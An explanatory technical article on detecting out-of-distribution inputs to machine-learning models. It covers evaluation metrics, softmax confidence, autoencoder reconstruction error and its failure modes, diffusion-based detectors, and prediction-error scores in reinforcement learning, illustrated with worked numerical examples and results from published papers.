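# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs from prediction error and weak activation as test data drifts

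## What is an out-of-distribution input, and how is a detector scored?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding, one input at a time, whether an input is unlike the data used to train a machine-learning model. A model learns from a finite sample, such as labelled photographs, recorded speech or robot logs, and its developers normally assume that later inputs will come from the same source. When that assumption fails, the model still returns an output in the usual format. For example, an image classifier with ten classes spreads its probability over those ten classes even when the picture shows only static. Researchers therefore look for a quantity in or around the model that behaves differently on unfamiliar inputs. Two candidates used across many kinds of model are errors in reconstructing or predicting the input, which grow, and internal activations, which weaken.

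A failing camera can produce out-of-distribution inputs. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) catalogued the ways a car's front camera can fail, including condensation, dirt, a cracked lens, dead pixels, and a signal processor that stops removing noise. Many of these failures leave the camera running, so the software keeps receiving images, but the images are altered. Ceccarelli and Secci applied the failures to photographs from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, and measured how much worse six object detectors performed. A photograph taken through a fogged lens can still show a pedestrian, but its pixels no longer resemble those the detectors learned from.

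The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating a similar problem with Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes involving the system, one of them fatal. Tesla had built a "degradation detection system" to detect when glare or airborne dust impaired the cameras, but in the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either missed the impairment or alerted the driver only just before impact. The investigation is still open and does not test any particular detection method. In a follow-up letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla how the system recognises an obscured view, and gave confidence scores and sensor monitoring as examples of what an answer might describe.

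### Kinds of shift, and drift

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that covers some 40 detection methods, found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one stricter than this: nearly all of the OOD probability must lie in regions where the ID distribution has practically none. A picture of a car meets this condition for a dataset of animals, but many real shifts do not. For example, if ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and test values follow one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1, the two distributions overlap everywhere. The test values are therefore not OOD in the strict sense, even though they come from a different distribution. Light noise on a photograph can produce the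 same kind of overlap, which prevents any detector from being perfect.

Covariate shift changes the appearance of the inputs but not the relation between input and label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives noise and the move from handwritten to typed characters as examples. Semantic shift introduces classes or situations that were absent from training. In the paper's example, a classifier of cats and dogs receives an airplane and has no correct label to choose.

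Researchers disagree about whether a covariate-shifted input is OOD. Zhang and colleagues count it as ID because a blurry dog is still a dog, and a good classifier should label it as one. *COOkeD* (2025) does the same. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead treats each type of image corruption as a separate OOD family. An alarm on an image from a fogged lens is therefore correct under the second definition and false under the first. Researchers studying noise and drift need the broader definition, which counts covariate-shifted inputs as OOD, because fog adds no new class. They then need to state which inputs were ID and which were OOD in every experiment.

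Semantic shift also comes in degrees. In *COOkeD*, near-OOD inputs differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD inputs also differ in appearance. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other objects as near OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far OOD. ImageNet has a thousand varied classes, too many to sort this way, so they grouped its OOD sets by how well existing detectors had performed on them. This is a little circular, because far-OOD results on ImageNet look good partly because the far-OOD sets were chosen for being easier to detect. Li and colleagues distinguish anomalies from OOD inputs, since an anomalous input may simply be a rare draw from the training distribution, with no shift.

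Drift is a change in the test distribution over time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) writes $p_t(X, y)$ for the joint distribution of inputs and labels at time $t$ and defines the width of a drift as $w = d_e - d_s$, its end time minus its start time. Abrupt drift has width zero, as when a stone cracks the lens. In gradual drift, the old and new distributions alternate until the new one takes over, as when a faulty lens heater fogs one frame in fifty, then one in ten, then most of them. In incremental drift, a single distribution moves continuously, as when dirt builds up. The paper also distinguishes virtual drift, a change in the input distribution $p(X)$, from real drift, a change in $p(y \mid X)$, the relation between input and label. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some authors reserve "concept drift"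 for real drift and others for slow change of any kind.

### The missing label

The model's error rate, the probability that its prediction $f(x)$ differs from the true label $y$, would be an obvious warning sign, but computing it requires $y$. Labels are available during training but generally not in use, since anyone who already had the right label for every input would not need the classifier. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes this problem for radar, where the deployed system receives echoes without labels for what produced them, so its operators can only estimate the error rate from unlabelled data.

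A detector can score an input by having a model rebuild it from a compressed or damaged copy and measuring the distance between the original and the reconstruction. The usual model is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then restores it. A detector can also have a model predict the next observation and measure the error once that observation arrives. A third option is to use the confidence of the classifier's output or the strength of its activations, often summarised as the feature norm, the length of the activation vector in a chosen layer. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) tabulated the scores used in several separately developed fields, and reconstruction error, distances and softmax confidence appear repeatedly.

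Each of these quantities is a proxy for the error and relies on an assumption about how unfamiliar inputs behave. A signal that depends only on the input cannot detect pure real drift, in which the correct labels for the same inputs change.

### Scores, thresholds and three measures

A detection score $S(x)$ gives each input a number, with higher values meaning the input is more likely to be OOD. Some papers use the opposite sign. A detector flags the input when $S(x) \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a chosen threshold.

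AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score separates OOD from ID inputs without requiring a choice of threshold. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so it can be computed by counting pairs. Suppose four ID inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and four OOD inputs score 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The OOD input scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81.

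| OOD score | ID scores below it | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 | 3 |
| 0.7 | all four | 4 |
| 0.9 | all four | 4 |

Thirteen of the sixteen pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. A tie would count as half a pair. AUROC is named for the area under a curve that plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of ID inputs flagged as the threshold is lowered. Here that area is also 13/16. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

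AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but an operator also needs a threshold $\lambda$. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when $\lambda$ is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. A detector can have a good AUROC and a bad FPR95. Suppose eighteen of twenty ID inputs score below 0.3, the other two score 0.8 and 0.9, and ten OOD inputs all score between 0.4 and 0.6. Every OOD input scores higher than eighteen of the twenty ID inputs, so the AUROC is 0.90. But accepting 95% of the ID inputs means accepting nineteen, which requires a threshold above 0.8. All ten OOD inputs score below that threshold, so the FPR95 is 100%. A threshold of 0.35 would reject all ten OOD inputs and only two ID inputs.

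This is true even of the best possible score, which for the two overlapping bell curves above is the value itself. Its AUROC is 0.92, but the threshold that accepts 95% of ID values also accepts 36% of OOD values.

FPR95 can also mislead because papers define it in opposite directions. Li and colleagues use the definition just given. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example with thirty inputs, the same detector and scores give an FPR95 of 100% under the first definition and 10% under the second.

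Published results also show the gap between the measures. Across fourteen ImageNet models, Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 above 60% for scores based on the classifier's outputs, so the detectors accepted most OOD inputs. In a comparison on five OOD sets for ImageNet, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports almost the same average AUROC for two older methods, ODIN (83.6%) and OpenMax (83.5%). But OpenMax has a much lower, and so better, FPR95 of 48.2%, compared with 55.4% for ODIN.

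The third measure, AUPRC (many papers write AUPR), is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags. The area averages precision over all levels of recall. Unlike AUROC, it depends on how common OOD inputs are. In the example with eight scores, the precisions at each OOD input, going down the ranking, are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/6, which average 0.85. If ID inputs were ten times as common but their scores had the same distribution, the AUROC would stay at 0.81, while the precisions would fall to 1, 1, 3/13 and 4/24, which average 0.60.

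A random detector's AUPRC is roughly the base rate of the positive class, so *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that rate beside every result. The paper gives an AUROC of 95% both for an image classifier with scene photographs as the OOD inputs and for a film-review classifier with product reviews as the OOD inputs. With OOD as the positive class, the AUPRC was 97% for the image classifier, where 67% of test inputs were OOD, and 60% for the film-review classifier, where 11% were OOD. A deployed system that rarely receives OOD inputs is closer to the second case.

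### The softmax baseline

The score that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested in those experiments is about the simplest that a classifier offers. The last layer outputs one number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad S(x) = -\max_k p_k .$$

The detection score rises as the classifier's confidence in its top class falls. This method is usually called maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested whether it could detect misclassified inputs and OOD inputs in images, text and speech.

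It did both better than chance in every case, but the margins varied widely. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the AUROC was 90% when the OOD inputs were random Gaussian noise and 85% when they were letters in printed typefaces. For a grammar tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, it was only 61% when the OOD inputs were weblogs, whose style is close to newswire.

The same number was badly misleading as a probability. The digit classifier gave pure noise an average confidence of 91%, although a noise image has no correct digit. This is largely because the exponential in the softmax turns modest differences between logits into near-certainty. With two classes, a gap of 2 yields 88% confidence, and a gap of 4 yields 98%. Detection still worked because it depends only on how inputs rank by confidence. Most real digits received more than 91%, and a randomly chosen digit got higher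 confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about nine times in ten.

MSP is still the usual baseline. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, uses it in the form above. How much later methods improve on it depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues found no method that won on every benchmark. On ImageNet, ReAct, which truncates unusually large activations, raised the far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 93.7% but the near-OOD AUROC only from 76.0% to 77.4%. However, *VOLTA* (2026) reports in its literature review that many methods that beat MSP at OOD detection are worse at separating a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones on ID inputs.

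Li and colleagues object to using softmax confidence to detect OOD inputs. Softmax confidence measures how sure a model is about which known label fits, and it can be low for an ID photograph that contains several objects. When they tested how well confidence-based scores distinguished such photographs from OOD images, the AUROC fell to about 0.6.

The reverse case, an unfamiliar input that barely lowers the classifier's confidence, was reported in 2016. Hendrycks and Gimpel added background noise to recordings for a speech classifier, and its error rate rose only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Because the noise did so little damage to the classification, it had little effect on confidence, and MSP averaged an AUROC of 80% over eight kinds of noise and a set of Chinese speech. They then attached a decoder that rebuilt the input and a small network that used the reconstruction to help score how normal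 the input looked. This raised the average to 97%. The comparison somewhat favors the added network, which had trained on artificially noised speech while MSP had not, but the test noises were of kinds absent from that training.

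## When does a large reconstruction error reveal an unfamiliar input?

The decoder that Hendrycks and Gimpel attached to their speech classifier belongs to a family of detectors that can also work without any classifier or labels. A developer trains a model on ID data alone, which the anomaly-detection literature calls normal data. In an autoencoder, the narrow layer holds a short list of numbers, the latent vector, from which the model rebuilds an input $x$ as $\hat{x}$. The detection score is usually the squared distance between the two:

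$$S(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 .$$

The method assumes that the latent vector, or bottleneck, has room only for patterns common in the training data. The reconstruction should then omit anything else in the input, increasing the error.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest model of this kind. It finds the $k$ perpendicular directions along which the training data vary most and rebuilds an input by projecting it onto the subspace they span. If the data have mean zero and the columns of $V$ are unit vectors along these directions, the reconstruction is $\hat{x} = VV^\top x$.

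Suppose all the training points lie on the line y = x, such as (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3), and PCA keeps one direction. The learned subspace is then that line. PCA rebuilds the point (1,0), which is close to the training data but off the line, as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. The point (100,100) is far from all the training data, but it lies on the line, so PCA rebuilds it exactly and the error is 0. A detector that uses this error would rank (100,100) as no more suspicious than the training points.

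Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that the same thing happens in any number of dimensions. Any point on the learned subspace has the form $a = Vc$ for some list of $k$ numbers $c$. Because the columns of $V$ are perpendicular and have length one, $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix, so

$$VV^\top a = V(V^\top V)c = Vc = a .$$

The error is zero whatever $c$ is. Moving outward along the subspace from the projection of a training point at the outer edge gives such a point $a$ far from the data. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from a training point to $a$ is its squared distance to its own projection plus the squared distance from that projection to $a$. The second term grows without limit, while the error stays at zero. A linear autoencoder, which has one linear layer to compress and one to rebuild, has the same flaw because its best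 solution uses the same subspace as PCA, though its coordinates there may differ.

Reconstruction error therefore detects inputs that move off the learned subspace, but not inputs that move along it. Random noise of equal strength in all $n$ input dimensions puts only a fraction $k/n$ of its energy along a $k$-dimensional subspace, so with a narrow bottleneck nearly all of the noise becomes error. A shift is harder to detect when it exaggerates a variation already present in the training data. For example, if overall brightness is one of the main directions, PCA can perfectly reconstruct the extra brightness of an image far brighter than any in training.

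### Nonlinear autoencoders

Most autoencoders put a nonlinear function after each layer, which lets them learn a curved surface. Two common choices are ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and the sigmoid, which levels off for very large and very negative inputs. Bouman and Heskes tested both on synthetic two-column data drawn from one cluster, two clusters or a noisy parabola. They trained small autoencoders with a single latent number and mapped the reconstruction error across the plane, including areas with no data.

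With ReLU, the region of near-perfect reconstruction extended well beyond the data. For the single cluster, the error in part of this empty region was lower than in much of the area the training points occupied. Bouman and Heskes's explanation is that no ReLU unit switches on or off past the edge of the data, so the network acts as a fixed linear map there and the argument for PCA applies approximately. The error can still rise eventually, because the encoder and decoder may not match exactly in that region.

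The sigmoid autoencoder did better on the single cluster, where its low-error region ended roughly where the data ended. With two clusters, however, a strip between them had lower reconstruction error than many of the training points. Sigmoids also make deep networks hard to train because gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers, so image autoencoders usually use ReLU in the hidden layers and a sigmoid only at the output.

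Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in an autoencoder of this mixed type, trained on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s from the MNIST dataset with a two-dimensional latent space. They searched that space for points with low error away from the training digits and decoded them. One image shared some strokes with the three digits but resembled none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the best-reconstructed training digit. Another autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for real digits.

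These gaps somewhat exaggerate the danger. The decoder generated both false images, so they lack the fine detail of real handwriting, which two latent numbers cannot store. A deliberate search also shows only that such inputs exist, not how often a deployed system would receive one. The failure appeared in only some runs, depending on the choice of digits and the random starting weights. In some runs the low-error regions vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. A developer with only ID data would struggle to tell whether their run had the failure.

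Ordinary unfamiliar images can also have low error. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, trained autoencoders on one MNIST digit at a time and used the other nine as OOD inputs. Reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 0.999 when the ID digit was 1, but only 0.778 when it was 8. This is likely because an autoencoder that can reconstruct the loops of an 8 can also reconstruct most of the other digits, while one trained on single strokes cannot.

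### Why do autoencoders rebuild unfamiliar inputs?

An autoencoder with a wide enough bottleneck could copy its input, which would make the training error zero and detection impossible. Some researchers blame this "identity shortcut" when detection fails. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, argue that a narrow bottleneck rules it out. Suppose one linear layer reduces $m$ activations to $k$ latent numbers and another expands them back. To copy every input, their weight matrices must multiply to the $m \times m$ identity matrix, which imposes $m^2$ equations on $2mk$ unknowns. Cai and colleagues conclude that no solution exists when $k < m/2$. In fact, no solution exists whenever $k < m$, because the product has rank at most $k$ and the identity has rank $m$.

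But an autoencoder that cannot copy every input may still copy some. In the diagonal example, PCA copies (100,100) exactly even though it cannot copy (1,0). Bouman and Heskes tested digit autoencoders with only two latent dimensions, so the identity shortcut cannot explain their failures.

Another possible explanation is that unfamiliar objects share low-level features, such as edges and textures, with ID photographs, and a strong decoder may be able to combine these features in new ways. Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, give this as a reason why autoencoders reconstruct anomalies well. It would also explain the difference between the 1s and the 8s. It is compatible with the geometric explanation, since an image made of familiar parts may well lie on or near the learned surface.

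Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, identified a cause that matters when a detector rebuilds a classifier's activations instead of the image. Within any region where no ReLU unit switches, an autoencoder computes a linear map plus a constant, $f(x) = \Gamma x + b$. Its error then satisfies

$$\lVert x - f(x) \rVert \le \lVert I - \Gamma \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert + \lVert b \rVert .$$

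The right-hand side shrinks as the vector $x$ gets shorter, so short vectors tend to have small errors. It is only an upper limit, so a short vector can still have a larger error than a long one. Classifiers often produce activations with a smaller norm for OOD images. The smaller norm can cancel the rise in reconstruction error, and a detector that relies on the error alone then fails.

Zhou's experiments show how severe the effect can be. The ID data were CIFAR-100, small photographs in a hundred classes. When the OOD inputs were crops from TinyImageNet, another photograph collection, an autoencoder that reconstructed the images reached an AUROC of 0.892. Reconstructing the classifier's activations instead lowered the AUROC to 0.367, which is worse than chance, but dividing each error by the norm of the original activation vector raised it to 0.986. With crops from the scene dataset LSUN,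 the three AUROCs were 0.700, 0.075 and 0.981. An AUROC of 0.075 means that an OOD image almost always had a smaller error than an ID image. The effect was milder for TinyImageNet images that had been shrunk instead of cropped, where reconstructing activations lowered the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.801.

### Repairs and their results

The simplest repair is a narrower bottleneck. Cai and colleagues argue that the latent vector should hold exactly as much information as the normal data contain. With less, the autoencoder rebuilds normal inputs badly, and with more, it has room for abnormal details. They tested this on two sets of chest X-rays (RSNA and VinDr-CXR) and two sets of brain scans (Brain Tumor and BraTS2021), with healthy scans as ID and diseased ones as OOD. The AUROC depended strongly on the number of latent dimensions:

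| Latent dimensions | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Four dimensions worked best for the X-rays, but the Brain Tumor detector scored 16 points lower with four dimensions than with 32. A developer who has only healthy scans cannot use the training error to choose the dimension, because that error keeps falling as the bottleneck widens. *MedIAnomaly* (2024), a comparison of medical anomaly detectors, found that adjusting the latent dimension was the most effective way to control the latent space. It also notes that developers of existing methods still choose the dimension from test results. Those results depend on the anomalies the detector is supposed to find without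 help, so the published AUROCs are probably too high.

Narrowing the bottleneck does nothing for the point (100,100), which PCA rebuilds perfectly with a single latent number. A distance measured in the latent space can detect that point, because its latent number is far from those of the training data. Denouden and colleagues added such a distance to the reconstruction error. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a latent vector $z$ lies from the training mean $\mu$ in units that account for the spread and correlation of the training vectors:

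$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)} ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training data's latent vectors. They divided the distance and the error by their respective standard deviations on held-out ID data, so that neither dominated the sum.

With 3 as the ID digit and eight latent numbers, adding the latent-space distance to the reconstruction error raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.912. With 5 as the ID digit, adding it lowered the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.802 with two latent numbers but raised it from 0.807 to 0.944 with 32. The distance usually helped most at moderate bottleneck sizes, where reconstruction error alone had begun to fail. When the bottleneck was as wide as the input, adding the distance often made detection worse. Using the distance also assumes that the ID data form one cluster. The blend of 0 and 1 that Bouman and Heskes found lies between two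 clusters in the latent space, so it could be closer to the overall mean than a real 0 and therefore be scored as more normal.

A memory module restricts what the decoder can receive. MemAE, a model by Gong and colleagues, compares the encoder's output with a fixed number of stored vectors, all learned from normal data, and weights each vector by its similarity to that output. It sets the smallest weights to zero and gives the decoder only the weighted sum of the remaining vectors, so the reconstruction has to come from a few normal prototypes. When Gong and colleagues gave a 9 to a MemAE trained on 5s, it returned a 5 of similar shape, which differs visibly from the input.

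The memory raised the average AUROC from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST, where each of the ten digits served in turn as the ID class. On street-surveillance video, where pedestrians were normal and vehicles were not, it raised the AUROC from 0.917 to 0.941. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.571 to 0.609, which is still close to chance. Cai and colleagues later compared MemAE with a plain autoencoder on the medical scans, giving both models 16 latent dimensions. MemAE improved the RSNA result from 0.675 to 0.696 but lowered the BraTS2021 result from 0.826 to 0.639. Bouman and Heskes object that the memory also makes a model worse at rebuilding normal inputs, which may explain drops like the one on BraTS2021.

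### Hidden values and negative log-likelihood

A model can also rebuild an input from a partly hidden copy, which works for data such as text and categories, where squared distance makes little sense. In *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection*, Zhang, Liang and Xie (2026) train a model on normal data to predict hidden values from the visible ones. To score a new input, their detector hides a random selection of its values and finds the probability $p$ that the model gives to each true value. The score is the average of $-\log p$ over the hidden values, repeated for several random selections and several amounts of hiding, so values with low probability add the most to it.

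In a synthetic test, each input is a list of 40 bits. In normal data, the bits are copies of one shared random bit, and each copy has an 8% chance of flipping. In anomalous data, one particular bit follows the opposite of the shared bit. That bit looks normal on its own because it is still 0 half the time and 1 half the time. But the other bits nearly always reveal the shared bit, and an ideal model then gives the expected value a probability of 0.92. When the particular bit is hidden, its average score is about 0.28 for normal data and about 2.33 for anomalous data, because its relationship to the other bits is broken. Across fourteen tabular datasets, the method had the best average rank among thirteen detectors.

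Squared error is a special case of the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p$. If a model predicts a bell curve with fixed standard deviation $s$ around its reconstruction, the negative log-likelihood equals $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 / 2s^2$ plus a constant, so both scores rank inputs in the same order. A generative model learns a probability distribution over whole inputs, so it can also compute $-\log p(x)$ for a complete image. This score seems ideal for detection because an OOD input should be improbable under the ID distribution.

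Generative models often give OOD images a higher likelihood than their own training data. Osada, Takahashi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty*, explain this by the difference between a distribution's point of highest density and the points it typically produces. For example, a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR image, has its highest density at the mean. But a random draw almost always lies about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ units away, because small deviations in thousands of dimensions add up. An input at the mean has a log-likelihood about 1,536 higher than a typical draw, although the distribution practically never produces such an input.

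A flat grey or low-contrast image is close to the mean in this sense, so a model can assign a simple, unfamiliar image a higher likelihood than a detailed training image. Smooth images can also receive a high likelihood because each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, even if the model never saw that kind of image in training.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, measured how badly this affects detection with diffusion models, the image generators described below. They used each of four image datasets as ID data against the other three: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the celebrity faces of CelebA and the house numbers of SVHN. Negative log-likelihood averaged an AUROC of 0.584. With CIFAR-100 as ID and the visually simpler house numbers as OOD, it was 0.481, and with the roles reversed it was 0.660. Simplicity cannot fully explain these results, because the AUROC was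 also below chance with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10, which contains similar photographs, as OOD. A score that corrects for image complexity also averaged only 0.576.

A typicality test instead checks whether an input's latent vector has roughly the usual length. Osada and colleagues point out that this ignores the vector's direction. In 1,000 dimensions, a vector with one entry of 31.6 and zeros everywhere else has the usual length, although an entry 31.6 standard deviations from the mean is essentially impossible. Their own detector combines typicality with reconstruction, using a normalizing flow, a network that maps each image to a latent vector and can run backwards. The detector moves the latent vector by an amount that grows with its deviation from the usual length, runs the network backwards to produce an image, and measures that image's distance from the original. Its average AUROC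 on full-size ImageNet photographs was above 0.95.

### Diffusion models and DUO

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from training images. To use one as a detector, the operator adds noise to a test image, has the model estimate the clean image, and measures the squared error. The added noise is in addition to any already in the test data. It serves the same purpose as the bottleneck because it destroys details that the model must then fill in from what it learned.

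Javid and colleagues show that this error can be misleading even with a perfectly trained model. Such a model minimizes average error by outputting the mean of the clean ID images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. They write the average OOD error minus the average ID error as the sum of two parts. The first measures how poorly the ID model fits the noisy OOD data and is never negative. The second measures how much harder OOD images are to denoise than ID images when the ideal model for each distribution is used. If OOD images are much easier to denoise, the second part is negative and can outweigh the first, giving OOD images the lower average error.

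In a one-dimensional version of their main example, the ID data take the values −1 and +1 equally often, and every OOD input is 0. If the detector adds noise with a standard deviation of 3, the model can hardly tell which value an ID input had, so its estimates stay close to 0. The average squared error, used as the score, is then about 0.9 for ID inputs and 0.1 for OOD inputs, which ranks them in the wrong order. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model identifies the ID values almost perfectly and pushes most OOD inputs toward −1 or +1. The ID error is then almost 0 and the OOD error is about 0.8, so the score ranks them correctly.

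The uncertainty in the estimate still distinguishes OOD inputs from ID inputs. A noisy input near 0 could have come from either ID value, so a small change to it produces a comparatively large change in the model's estimate. Javid and colleagues proved that, in their version of the example, this uncertainty is higher on average for OOD inputs at every noise level. But the difference can be very small. In the one-dimensional case at the higher noise level, the variance of the possible clean values averages about 0.91 for OOD inputs and 0.90 for ID inputs. This fits their decision to measure sensitivity only at low and intermediate noise.

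The DUO detector measures sensitivity in an intermediate layer, because later layers may cancel the response before it reaches the output. It shifts the noisy image slightly back and forth in 32 random directions, records how the layer's activations change, and adds up the strength of the three largest patterns of change. DUO chooses the layer without OOD data by testing which one best separates ID images from their rotated and flipped copies. It then rescales the sensitivity and the reconstruction error to a common scale and takes a weighted average, with the weight also set using only ID data.

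On the twelve pairs of datasets, DUO averaged an AUROC of 0.897. EigenScore, which estimates uncertainty at the model's output, averaged 0.838, and DDPM-OOD, which relies on reconstruction, averaged 0.817. DUO took 0.28 seconds per image, and EigenScore took 9.48 seconds. With high-resolution photographs of human faces as ID, and animal faces and microscope images as OOD, DUO averaged 0.999, compared with 0.826 for GEPC, another recent diffusion detector.

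The results behind these averages vary widely between pairs of datasets. With CIFAR-10 as ID and celebrity faces as OOD, DDPM-OOD scored 0.642 and DUO 0.872. With CIFAR-100 as ID and the same faces as OOD, DUO scored only 0.544, while DiffPath, which follows the path an image takes as the diffusion model turns it into noise, scored 0.887. With CIFAR-100 as ID and house numbers as OOD, DDPM-OOD scored slightly higher than DUO, at 0.870 against 0.839. DUO also needs a diffusion model trained on the ID data and 197 passes through it for each image, which is a lot of computation for a detector that must check every camera frame.

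## What can errors in predicting the next observation reveal?

When data arrive in sequence, a model can predict the next observation, which then serves as a label that nobody had to supply. For example, a robot that pushes a cart soon measures where the cart went, and a language model that reads a document soon receives the next word. The one-step prediction error is the difference between the predicted and actual observations.

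An autoencoder may copy an unfamiliar input well, but a forecasting model can't copy the next observation because it makes its prediction before that observation exists. Prediction error can also reveal some real drift, which a score computed from the input alone cannot detect. If a robot's motor weakens, the same position and command lead to a different next position, and the prediction error rises.

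However, prediction error also rises when a familiar process is random, as when gusts of wind push a drone about. And some faults make observations easier to predict. A camera stuck on one image may produce very small errors if the training data included still scenes.

### Prediction error and ensemble disagreement

Much of the research concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each state. The state $s_t$ is a list of measurements at time $t$, such as position and speed, and the action $a_t$ affects what comes next. PEDM, short for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, uses several neural networks that learn from ID data to predict $s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$ and $a_t$. Each network outputs a bell curve over possible next states. In the version that Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, describe, the detector draws $K$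 samples from each of $M$ networks and keeps the smallest squared error:

$$S_t = \min_{m,k} \left\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m,k)} \right\rVert^2 .$$

Keeping only the smallest error among the sampled predictions makes the score less sensitive to ordinary randomness. If a cart on a bumpy track can stop in either of two places, some samples should fall near each, so either outcome should get a low score.

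Ensemble disagreement uses similar networks but ignores the outcome. It measures how far the networks' predictions lie from their average $\bar{s}_{t+1}$:

$$S_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left\lVert \hat{s}_{t+1}^{(m)} - \bar{s}_{t+1} \right\rVert^2 .$$

Networks trained from different random weights or on different samples of the data tend to agree where training data were plentiful and disagree where they were scarce.

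Suppose three networks predict a cart's position, in metres, after a push. For simplicity, PEDM draws one sample from each network, and the disagreement score uses the same three samples.

| Situation | Predictions | Outcome | PEDM | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar position, working motor | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0067 |
| Familiar position, weak motor | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 2.5 | 0.16 | 0.0067 |
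| Unfamiliar position, working motor | 7, 9, 11 | 9.1 | 0.01 | 2.67 |

With the weak motor, the cart stops short of every prediction, and PEDM's score is 64 times higher than with the working motor. The networks' disagreement does not change, because the starting position and the command are familiar. At the unfamiliar position, the networks extrapolate differently, so their disagreement is 400 times higher. But one prediction happens to be close to the outcome, so PEDM's score stays low. Drawing more samples makes such matches more common.

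Disagreement is useful in practice because it can be computed before the agent acts. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) tested a related score, the spread among the outputs of an ensemble of the agent's own networks. The ID data came from simulations with standard physics, and the OOD data from the same simulations with altered physics. On Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.993 when the pole was four times its normal length, but only 0.833 when gravity was ten times as strong. On Pendulum, where the agent swings a pole upright, its best AUROC was 0.619. These are the best scores among many altered versions, so a typical alteration was probably harder to detect.

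### Slow faults and correlated noise

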